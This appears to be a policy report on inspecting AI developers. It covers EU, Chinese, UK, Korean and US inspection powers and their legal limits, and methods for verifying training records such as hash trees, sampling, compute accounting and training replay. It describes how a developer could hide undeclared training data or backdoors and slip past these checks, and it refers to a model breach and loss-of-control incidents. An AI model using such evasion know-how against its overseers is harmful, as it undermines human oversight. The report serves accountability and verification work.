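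### Last resort or fit for purpose

The Act allows access to a high-risk system's source code only as a last resort. The Commission may, however, request a general-purpose model's weights as soon as it begins an evaluation, if the evaluation requires them.

There is a good case for the stricter rule where it applies. Dozens of national authorities will use it, and their experience of protecting secrets varies. The companies they inspect are often small and may own little besides their software. In most cases the authority will want to know how the system treats people, which it can usually learn from data, logs and queries. A fixed order also lets the company check whether the authority followed it, by asking what the authority tried first and why that failed.

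The provider supplies the documents that the authority must work through before it can see the source code, so a slow or evasive company can delay the point at which they count as insufficient. The authority must also show that it needs code it has not seen. The sequence puts source code last, as if it were the deepest layer of the system, which is often untrue of AI. An authority could meet both conditions, read the code and find that the information it needs is in the model's weights.

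Tying access to its purpose avoids these problems. Some questions about a model cannot be answered from any document, and making evaluators read the documents first would waste time while millions of people may be using the model. The Commission is also a single authority that will deal with relatively few companies, most of them large, so it can set up secure arrangements with each.

But "appropriate" is vague, and the Commission is the first to interpret it. A company that disagrees faces a deadline and a possible fine, and a court may not rule until long after the evaluators have seen what they asked for. Employee-level access at several leading developers would also make the AI Office an attractive target for spies, even if it never stored any weights.

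On balance the split seems reasonable, because national authorities mostly investigate what a system has done, while the AI Office often has to investigate what a model could do. It works less well when a national authority suspects that something, such as an objective, is hidden in a high-risk system's weights, because Article 74 gives it no clear way to look. One sensible reading would let the authority treat a check as insufficient if it can explain in advance why the check could not answer the question. The authority would still follow the order of escalation but could skip steps that cannot succeed.

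### Where the powers run out

AI Office officials may enter only premises "located in the Union". Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for entry, although access to the infrastructure that hosts a model might in practice involve a visit. Many leading developers keep their researchers and much of their computing in the United States, so the Office could not arrive unannounced where a model was trained. It can inspect remotely, demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

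Remote access may be enough for most questions, since a company can provide both documents and model access over a network. It is least adequate when the authority suspects an undeclared model or training run, because remote inspectors see only what the company has connected them to.

The bigger problem for now is that the rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 74 is in force, but its rights to data sets and source code apply to high-risk systems, and the provisions that define those systems do not apply until the same dates. Until then, a national authority can enforce the Act's transparency rules and its bans, such as the one on certain harmful ways of scoring people. It would have to rely mainly on the general law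 on product inspections for access.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Its provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model without complying, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The AI Office's powers over systems have exceptions too. Even when one company made both the system and the model, the Office does not supervise:

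- AI related to products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by law enforcement, border authorities and financial institutions
- AI for the administration of justice

It also does not supervise deployers outside the provider's corporate group. These stay with national authorities, which often know the sector better. However, a single investigation may then need two authorities with different powers.

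It is also unclear whether the Act applies to models that a company is still testing. The Act exempts research activities, and Stanciuc reports that lawyers questioned in October whether the Act applies to the summer's breaches, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers the main model in the Hugging Face attack, which was unreleased, the Commission could have extensive access to OpenAI's products but no right to examine that model.

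### Who could inspect the benefits assistant

In the benefits case, the software firm bought its model from another company, so the national authority, not the AI Office, supervises the assistant. The AI Office supervises the AI company as the provider of the underlying model. The table shows how the records divide between the two regulators once the high-risk rules apply to the assistant.

| What the investigation needs | Who has it | Who can demand it, and how |
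|---|---|---|
| Logs of applications and fraud flags | Benefits agency | National authority, under its general powers over deployers |
| Past decisions used in training, test applications, documentation | Software firm | National authority, under Article 74(12) |
| Source code of the assistant | Software firm | National authority, under Article 74(13), if other checks fall short |
| Training and test records of the underlying model | AI company | AI Office, under Article 91 |
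| The underlying model, with its weights if the evaluation needs them | AI company | AI Office, under Article 92 |

Suppose the logs show that fraud flags for seasonal workers doubled in the week the AI company changed its model. The national authority can establish this from the agency's records and can check the software firm's part in it, but the explanation may lie with the AI company. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get information about the underlying model and still cannot finish its investigation, Article 75(3) of the Act allows it to send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then enforces access and has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, but the national authority gets no right to examine the model itself.

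Under Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies, can also obtain documentation kept under the Act. They do so through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the provider or deployer for it where necessary.

But the assistant has already been in use for a year. Unless the software firm significantly changes the assistant's design after 2 December 2027, the duties for high-risk systems will not apply to the firm or the agency until August 2030. A new version of the underlying model might count as such a change, especially if it altered how the assistant flags applications, though the firm would have a reason to argue that it does not.

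If the agency had bought the assistant directly from the AI company, the AI Office would supervise the company for both the assistant and the model, and could inspect any premises the company has in the Union. The national authority would still supervise the agency. To examine the agency's logs, the AI Office would need that authority's help, which the Act requires whenever an investigation in a member state involves a public body's data or AI system.

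## Inspection powers in other countries and the legal limits on them

American officials could physically reach the records of most leading AI developers, but they currently have less power to inspect AI companies than officials in China, the United Kingdom and South Korea have to inspect the companies they regulate.

### China, the United Kingdom and South Korea

Article 19 of China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to explain to inspectors, on request, the sources, amount and types of their training data, how people labelled it, and how the algorithm works. Providers must also give inspectors any technical and data support they need. The required explanations cover much of what a training manifest would contain.

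Inspectors do not need to suspect a breach. The article also does not require them to try less intrusive means first, whereas Article 74 of the EU AI Act does for source code. They must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The article does not mention model weights, and "technical support" is vague enough that the regulator can largely decide what it includes.

In the United Kingdom, the closest equivalent is in the Online Safety Act 2023, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Section 100 lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work, including information the company would have to generate. Ofcom can also require a company to let it watch remotely, in real time, as an algorithm operates or as the company runs a type of test Ofcom has specified. An official who watches a test can see which inputs the company used and whether it left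 out bad results. The company keeps the model and the data.

Ofcom can enter business premises too, after at least seven days' notice or with a warrant. But its powers apply only to the services the Act regulates. As passed in 2023, the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography sites, and a chatbot may be none of these. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok. Ofcom said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating the images.

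South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to AI in general. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand material from an AI company, or send officials to investigate, if it suspects or receives a complaint that the company has breached certain duties on transparency, safety or "high-impact" AI. The officials may enter the company's offices and examine its books, documents and other materials. However, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

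### The American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, enforcement and whistleblower protection as common features of these laws, but not inspections.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Developers may redact what they publish and must keep the unredacted text for five years, but SB 53 gives no official a routine right to read it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

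Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Private auditors, rather than state inspectors, will examine the developers' internal records. In all three states, officials come closest to inspection when an attorney general suspects a violation and uses general investigative powers to demand documents.

The table applies these laws to the benefits assistant.

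| Law | Can officials inspect for themselves? | Would it cover the benefits assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Yes | Probably not, because caseworkers use it and the public does not |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Yes, including by watching tests | No, because it is not one of the online services the Act regulates |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Yes, after a suspicion or complaint | Yes, because public bodies' decisions on who qualifies for a service count as high-impact |
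| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | No, they receive reports | No, because these laws concern catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, private auditors do it | No, for the same reason |

Because the assistant processes personal data, Britain's data protection regulator could inspect it instead. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the regulator can require an organisation to admit inspectors, show them documents and equipment, and let them observe the processing.

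### Proposals in Washington

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of the federal proposals. The most developed began as the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for comment on 4 June (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the 269-page draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would certify private "independent verification organizations" to audit developers.

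On 23 July the two introduced part of the draft in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees that day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of the bill's sponsors wanted a committee vote in September and new language, prompted by the Hugging Face breach, on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

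The bill provides for two kinds of private inspection. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety framework. The very largest, those with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months.

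Both the auditor and the verifier could see records and systems and talk to staff, but the developer could restrict the auditor more. It could make the auditor read everything on the developer's premises and forbid copying and even note-taking. Any restrictions on the verifier would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting secrets, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limits on its access. An auditor who cannot take notes would struggle to support a finding about a long training run, so the verifier's narrower wording would be better for both.

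The government would see this evidence second-hand. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the verifier's report at the same time as the company, and could ask for the unredacted version and the supporting material. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for instance after a critical safety incident. But the bill's audit provisions do not let officials enter a developer's offices or test its models themselves. To see logs that the verifier never asked for, the Under Secretary would have to order another assessment.

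This would still have been a big improvement in the summer of 2026. The bill counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach within 72 hours of realising what had happened, if its models were large enough to qualify. The Under Secretary could then have ordered an assessment by a verifier entitled to see the systems that METR's reviewers could not search.

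The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. A developer that learned to build equally capable models with less computing could therefore escape the rules.

It would also override state laws on the same subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws to be overridden. The federal government would first have to write licensing rules and find organisations to license, and developers could then have another year before they had to retain a verifier. If the state laws lapsed on enactment, there would be a period when neither they nor the federal verification requirement applied. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the original draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping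 override of state law meant it would do more harm than good.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI itself evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model, and the company could release the model if CAISI missed the deadline. In a commentary with the same title, Khan (2026) points out that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Khan adds that, with roughly five frontier developers to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

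Another proposal is an industry-funded watchdog similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published such a plan in July. Soon afterwards, Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which President Trump had not yet seen. Companies wanted something more predictable than the government's recent interventions, such as the US export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily in June.

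It is not clear what such a watchdog could inspect. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy ask whether its access to models would be guaranteed or left to each company. They want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased internal systems, so that companies could not quietly withdraw either. FINRA gets access through membership. Most firms that deal with the public must join before they can trade, and members must let FINRA's staff inspect and copy their books. An AI watchdog would have comparable power only if developers had to join it before releasing models in the United States. Hassabis's plan would eventually impose that requirement, after a voluntary period.

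In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have 72 hours to tell the department. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft.

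### Searches without a warrant

If Congress or a state created inspectors, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution would limit their powers, because it protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If a company refuses entry, an inspector normally needs a warrant. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that an inspector can get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a breach, by showing that officials chose the business under a general, neutral plan.

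"Closely regulated" industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police without a warrant had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft, and had found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspections of this kind:

- the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry
- inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work
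- the law does the job of a warrant, by telling owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and by limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope

The Court read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and officers could arrest on the spot any hotelkeeper who refused. The Court struck the rule down because hotelkeepers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards.

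AI developers could plausibly argue that theirs is not one of the closely regulated industries that can be inspected without a warrant, since its regulation is recent and thin. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the US Supreme Court said that the age of the regulation cannot be decisive, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. A law that made frontier developers register, set detailed safety duties and spelled out when inspectors could come would strengthen the government's case.

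It would be safer to draft the law as if the exception did not apply. The authority would make a written demand, and the company could challenge it in front of a judge or hearing officer before any penalty began. The company might delete records in the meantime. In *Patel* the Court suggested that police who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing. An order to preserve the data could protect AI logs in the same way, provided the authority could check that the company obeyed it.

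Most of an audit without the model's weights does not involve searching premises, because an agency can demand manifests, test results and logs by subpoena, a legal order to produce them. American courts generally enforce a subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's powers and the request is specific and relevant. A company could more easily resist a request for "all training records" than one for the data sources and filters of a named model.

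Using private inspectors may not avoid the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches. A court might take the same view of inspections by a licensed verifier whom the law requires a company to admit. The FRONTIER Act's access provisions do not give a company a hearing before it has to comply. The government would have to sue to collect any penalty, so the company would eventually get a hearing, but the penalty could grow every day until then. Adding a quick way to challenge a request would remove most of this risk with little downside.

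### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements limit what an authority can demand from a foreign company. Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) bars each country from requiring access to source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. The ban also covers an algorithm "expressed in that source code".

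The same article has an exception that lets regulators and courts require a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. So Canada could demand the code behind an American company's fraud-flagging system while investigating a complaint, but it probably could not make every American developer deposit its code with a regulator before selling in Canada.

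The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which includes Japan, Australia, Canada and, since December 2024, the United Kingdom, has a similar ban in Article 14.17, but with different exceptions. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government may also require changes to source code to make the software comply with the law. The article does not expressly mention inspections, so a regulator would have to argue that a demand made during an investigation is not a condition of sale, or rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

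These clauses should rarely obstruct an audit, because documents, data sets, test results and logs are not source code. Weights are probably not source code either, since nobody writes them. The clauses also protect only owners from another member country. The United States is not in the CPTPP, so it could not use Article 14.17 to object if Ofcom demanded an American company's code.

### Records held abroad

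The more serious obstacle is that neither the AI Office nor a national authority can send inspectors into a building abroad without the host country's agreement. South Korea requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint a local representative. This gives the ministry someone to send its demands to, but the records may still be in California.

Ofcom's experience with 4chan, an American message board, shows that a regulator can have a clear legal right to information but no practical way to collect it. Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risk of illegal content and got no satisfactory reply. In August 2025, 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court, arguing that the regulator had no authority over it, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000.

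The country where records are stored may forbid their release. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A developer in China that received a foreign demand for training logs might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

An authority in this position can still restrict access to its own market. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used that data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Under Article 20 of China's generative AI measures, the authorities can have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. In Britain,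 Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms or internet providers to stop dealing with a service.

The threat of exclusion from a market can work when the company or its government has enough to lose. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, but for years China did not let it fully inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and that December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time.

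A small country has less bargaining power, because a developer may leave its market rather than open its records. The country could strengthen its position by acting with others, for instance by requesting the same records at the same time as the EU.

Market pressure is weakest against developers that publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek does. An authority can block the company's own app, but people can still download the model and run it themselves. The authority can also download the model and test it as deeply as it likes without permission. But it still needs the company to provide the record of how the model was trained, and blocking the app may remove the company's last reason to do so.

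## Checking the training manifest

A training manifest is the company's own account of how it trained the model. An entry may misdescribe its data, or the manifest may leave something out. Inspectors can check entries against a sample of the data they describe. Omissions are harder to find because the evidence for them has to come from outside the manifest.

Even a perfect manifest would not show how the system treats people. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that the same hiring data can produce a system that discriminates and one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses it. The data does show where the developer got its material and how carefully it cleaned that material.

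### What a manifest should contain

A manifest that inspectors can check must list individual data files, not just their sources. EU law already requires some of this information. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep. Annex IV does the same for high-risk systems, although this duty has been postponed. Providers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of their training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

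| Manifest entry | Annex XI (general-purpose models) | Annex IV (high-risk systems) | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data and how the provider got them | Yes | Yes, with a general description | Main sources only |
| Amount of data | Number of data points | Scope and main characteristics | Three very broad ranges |
| Filtering and cleaning | Yes | Yes | Only for copyright opt-outs and illegal content |
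| Training methods | Yes, with the main design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing used | Yes, with training time | Yes | No |
| List of files, with versions and hashes | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Code version, random seeds and order of the data | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Saved checkpoints, and failed or abandoned runs | Not listed | Not listed | No |

An authority may still ask for the items in the last three rows, because Annex XI sets only a minimum and Article 91 lets the AI Office request whatever else it needs. But a provider can hand over only what it kept, and neither annex requires it to keep random seeds or the logs of an abandoned run.

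The public summary is too coarse for an audit. The Commission kept it coarse to protect trade secrets. A provider gives the amount of training text only as less than 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It must name a publicly available dataset only if that dataset makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type used in training. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text could therefore leave a dataset of almost 300 billion tokens unnamed. For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider discloses only that it has such licences and what types of data they cover, such as text or images. For web data it scraped itself, it lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. The AI Office checks whether the provider has filled in the form properly, but not whether the provider used a particular work.

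Some companies will also have less documentation to inspect. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendment extended simplified technical documentation from small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps". The software firm in the benefits case might well qualify.

### Fixing the record in time

A manifest is weak evidence if the provider can rewrite it after a complaint arrives. The provider can make such changes detectable by computing a hash, or fingerprint, of every data file and depositing the hashes with the authority.

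For millions of files, a hash tree is more practical. The provider hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. With four files whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, and H as the hash function:

root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )

The authority needs to hold only the root, which is a few dozen characters long. To prove that file 3 is in the tree, the provider shows the file, h₄ and the combined hash of files 1 and 2, and the inspector recomputes the root. For a million files, the provider needs to supply only about 20 hashes with the file. The data can therefore stay on the provider's premises while the authority keeps a fixed reference to all of it. If privacy law later requires the provider to delete someone's record, it can leave that record's hash in place, and the inspector can still verify the remaining files.

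A digital signature on the root shows which company vouched for it, and a deposit with the authority or a time-stamping service shows when it did so. A root deposited before training rules out later editing, but one deposited after the authority opens its investigation shows only that nobody has edited the list since the deposit.

These checks do not show that the manifest is true. Suppose the software firm labels three years of old benefit decisions "reviewed for bias" when nobody reviewed them. The hash preserves the false label exactly as it would a true one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which describes a training ledger built from hashes, says that checking the ledger establishes the integrity of the record but not that the company carried out the training correctly. The signature does add accountability, because a company that signed a false record cannot later swap it for a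 better one and call the first a draft.

### Sampling for accuracy

To test the entries, an inspector picks files at random and compares each with its description. If the manifest lists a file as licensed news articles from 2023, the inspector opens it to check the contents and asks for the licence. The inspector should pick the files only after the provider has deposited the root, so that the provider cannot find out which files will be checked and alter them first.

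The chance of finding at least one misdescribed file is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the manifest misdescribes 1% of files, each randomly chosen file has a 99% chance of being described correctly. The chance that 300 such files are all described correctly is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Three hundred checks work about as well for 200 million files as for 200,000, so a small team can do this. If the manifest misdescribes only 0.1% of files, the inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same probability.

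The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every bad entry they check. If they notice only half, the probability of detection with 300 checks falls to 78%. The formula also treats all files alike, although one file may hold a billion tokens and another a thousand. Inspectors can weight files by size by choosing tokens at random and opening the file that contains each one.

If 300 checks find nothing wrong, the share of misdescribed files is probably below 1%. But in the benefits case, 1% of the 200,000 past decisions is 2,000 people, who could all be seasonal workers. An authority that already suspects a problem with one group should draw a separate sample from that group's files.

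Sampling the listed files cannot reveal omissions from the manifest. Suppose the manifest accurately lists 180,000 decisions but omits another 20,000 that the firm used. Because f is zero among the listed files, the formula gives zero for any n. Even an inspector who read all 180,000 would learn nothing about the rest. The benefits agency could help here because it knows how many decisions it sent. A company that gathered its data from the open web has no such supplier, but its payments for computing could offer another check.

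### Checking completeness against computing records

Training a language model on more text takes more computing, by a fairly predictable amount. The usual approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more.

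If a manifest lists a model of 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the training should have taken 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need 2.25 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 6.25 million hours, so 10,000 such chips would need about 26 days.

Suppose the logs of the computing cluster show 9 million chip-hours. The extra 2.75 million would be enough to train the same model on another 6.6 trillion tokens that the manifest doesn't mention. The authority should ask about the extra hours, but the gap alone doesn't prove that the developer hid anything, because it could have other causes. Runs crash, and engineers restart them from the last saved point or abandon them. Teams run many small experiments before choosing settings. Later training also uses computing, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model produces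 large amounts of text and learns from how well it scores.

The estimate of chip speed may be wrong too. If the chips performed only 2.8 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the declared training would account for almost all of the 9 million hours. So the inspector needs the measured speed of the run and a breakdown of the hours by job. A provider that cannot account for 30% of its computing has at least kept poor records, since failed runs and experiments normally leave logs, and often saved weights. The inspector can compare these with the provider's explanation.

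The inspector also has to use the right N in the formula. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and N should count only those. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) gives the example of Kimi K2, which has roughly a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token. An inspector who used the full trillion would overestimate the computing required about thirtyfold, and a developer could hide a very large training run in the difference.

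Annex XI requires all the inputs for the calculation, including the provider's count of operations, so an auditor can easily check whether the figures are consistent. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 chips, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. But comparing one company figure with another mostly checks whether the company did its arithmetic correctly. Bills from a cloud provider, electricity records or logs from the cluster's scheduling software are better evidence, because a company would have to falsify several of them consistently to deceive an auditor.

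Matching totals do not prove that a manifest is complete. A company could replace declared data with the same amount of undeclared data and use the same amount of computing. Small additions are also indistinguishable from normal variation in computing use. If the software firm's 200,000 decisions average 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them with a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 83 chip-hours, and the 20,000 omitted decisions account for about eight. An inspector would not notice a difference of eight chip-hours, but the omitted decisions could be the reason seasonal workers wait longer.

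The hidden training could also have happened in another data centre, whose logs the authority has never seen. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes attaching recording devices to the network inside data centres. Inspectors would then compare random samples of the traffic with records the operator had committed to beforehand. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead proposes verifying that a data centre is not doing frontier training at all. It relies on the claim that serving a model splits naturally into separate compartments of work, while frontier training cannot. To use either method, the authority would still have to know that the data centre exists.

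### Replaying parts of the training

Computing records may show that something is missing, but not what the company trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to check the training data more directly. They defined a "proof of training data" as a procedure by which a developer convinces an outsider that particular data produced a particular set of weights. They describe their own method as a toolkit of heuristics, and it is not a mathematical proof.

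The developer gives the inspector a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order used, the code, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The inspector then needs a way to tell a real transcript from an invented one.

One danger is that the developer trains on forbidden data and afterwards searches for an innocent dataset that seems to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed, the number that starts all the random choices in training, from the data itself:

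seed = H( H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r )

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the pieces of data, and r is a random number the developer picks. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order, which would not match the checkpoints. This protection works only if the developer sets it up before training begins, so an authority cannot add it to a model already in use.

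The inspector can also test whether the declared data left its mark on the model. Choi and colleagues found that a model predicts a piece of text unusually well just after training on it, and that the advantage then fades. They measure it as:

memorisation = average prediction error on unused text − prediction error on this text

If the training transcript is accurate, the model's memorisation of each batch of data peaks at the first checkpoint after training on that batch. This pattern is missing from invented checkpoints and from texts that the developer claims to have used but skipped. The test could distinguish an accurate segment of the transcript from one in which the developer had skipped 5% of the data. With a sample of 1% of the data, these checks take about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

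Like sampling, the memorisation test cannot find undeclared data, because the inspector has no copy of it to test. To find it, the inspector has to retrain a segment, starting from one checkpoint and using only the declared data, then check whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. In experiments on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, Choi and colleagues secretly added either 50% more ordinary web text or 5% computer code to one of 18 segments. The memorisation test detected neither addition. Both produced an unusually large change in the weights during that segment, and retraining confirmed that something was wrong.

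The 1.3% excludes retraining. Retraining one of the 18 segments takes nearly 6% of the compute used for the whole run, or about 350,000 chip-hours in the 100-billion-parameter example. The inspector also needs hardware like the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to rerun the segment and save checkpoints more often, then repeating this on ever shorter stretches until the authority has enough compute to check one itself.

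Even when the developer has been honest, a rerun will not match the original exactly. As *OVIG* (2026) explains, different chips and software add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance. The inspector risks missing cheating if the tolerance is too loose and making false accusations if it is too tight.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which Choi and colleagues acknowledge:

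- It can miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments, so it cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).
- The protection from the seed doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know the data in advance.
- The evidence for the memorisation effect comes from language models of up to 1 billion parameters.
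- The inspector sees the data, code and weights, which is exactly what companies most want to protect.

Choi and colleagues suggest a way to disclose the training data and weights without giving the inspector copies. The inspector could hold only hashes, while the full data and weights go onto an isolated cluster that both sides trust. This method would involve supervised access to the weights, so documents alone are not enough.

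### Recording the training as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer method that catches added data better. The developer's machines write a signed record at every training step. It contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, and of the other values that the training software carries from step to step. Each record is linked to the previous one, so nobody can remove a step without breaking the chain. The system also replays a random selection of steps to check that the declared data produced the recorded change.

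Liu and Sharma tested this on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the largest run, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. By replaying 1% of training steps, they almost always detected additions, removals and substitutions at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The statistical test from Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect additions.

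The sampling formula also applies to replay, with f as the share of steps replayed and n as the number of dishonest steps. Replaying 1% of steps has a 95% chance of catching a developer who cheated in 300 steps, but a slightly less than 10% chance of catching one who cheated in ten. Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through the run in their experiments, whereas a careful cheat would concentrate it in fewer steps.

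Their practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own computers, and they assume that the developer cannot forge or alter it. This may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, one of their intended uses, but it is a lot to assume of a large AI company that has hundreds of security engineers and wants to avoid a fine.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

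With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer would, in principle, not have to show the inspector anything confidential. Such a proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. The developer could prove that it trained a model on the files behind a particular root while keeping the files and the weights secret.

The difficulty is how much computation the proofs require. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the model, takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for the examples above, proving the software firm's 83 chip-hours of training would take 83,000 chip-hours, which a determined authority might conceivably justify, but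 proving the 6.25 million chip-hours behind the underlying model would take more than 6 billion.

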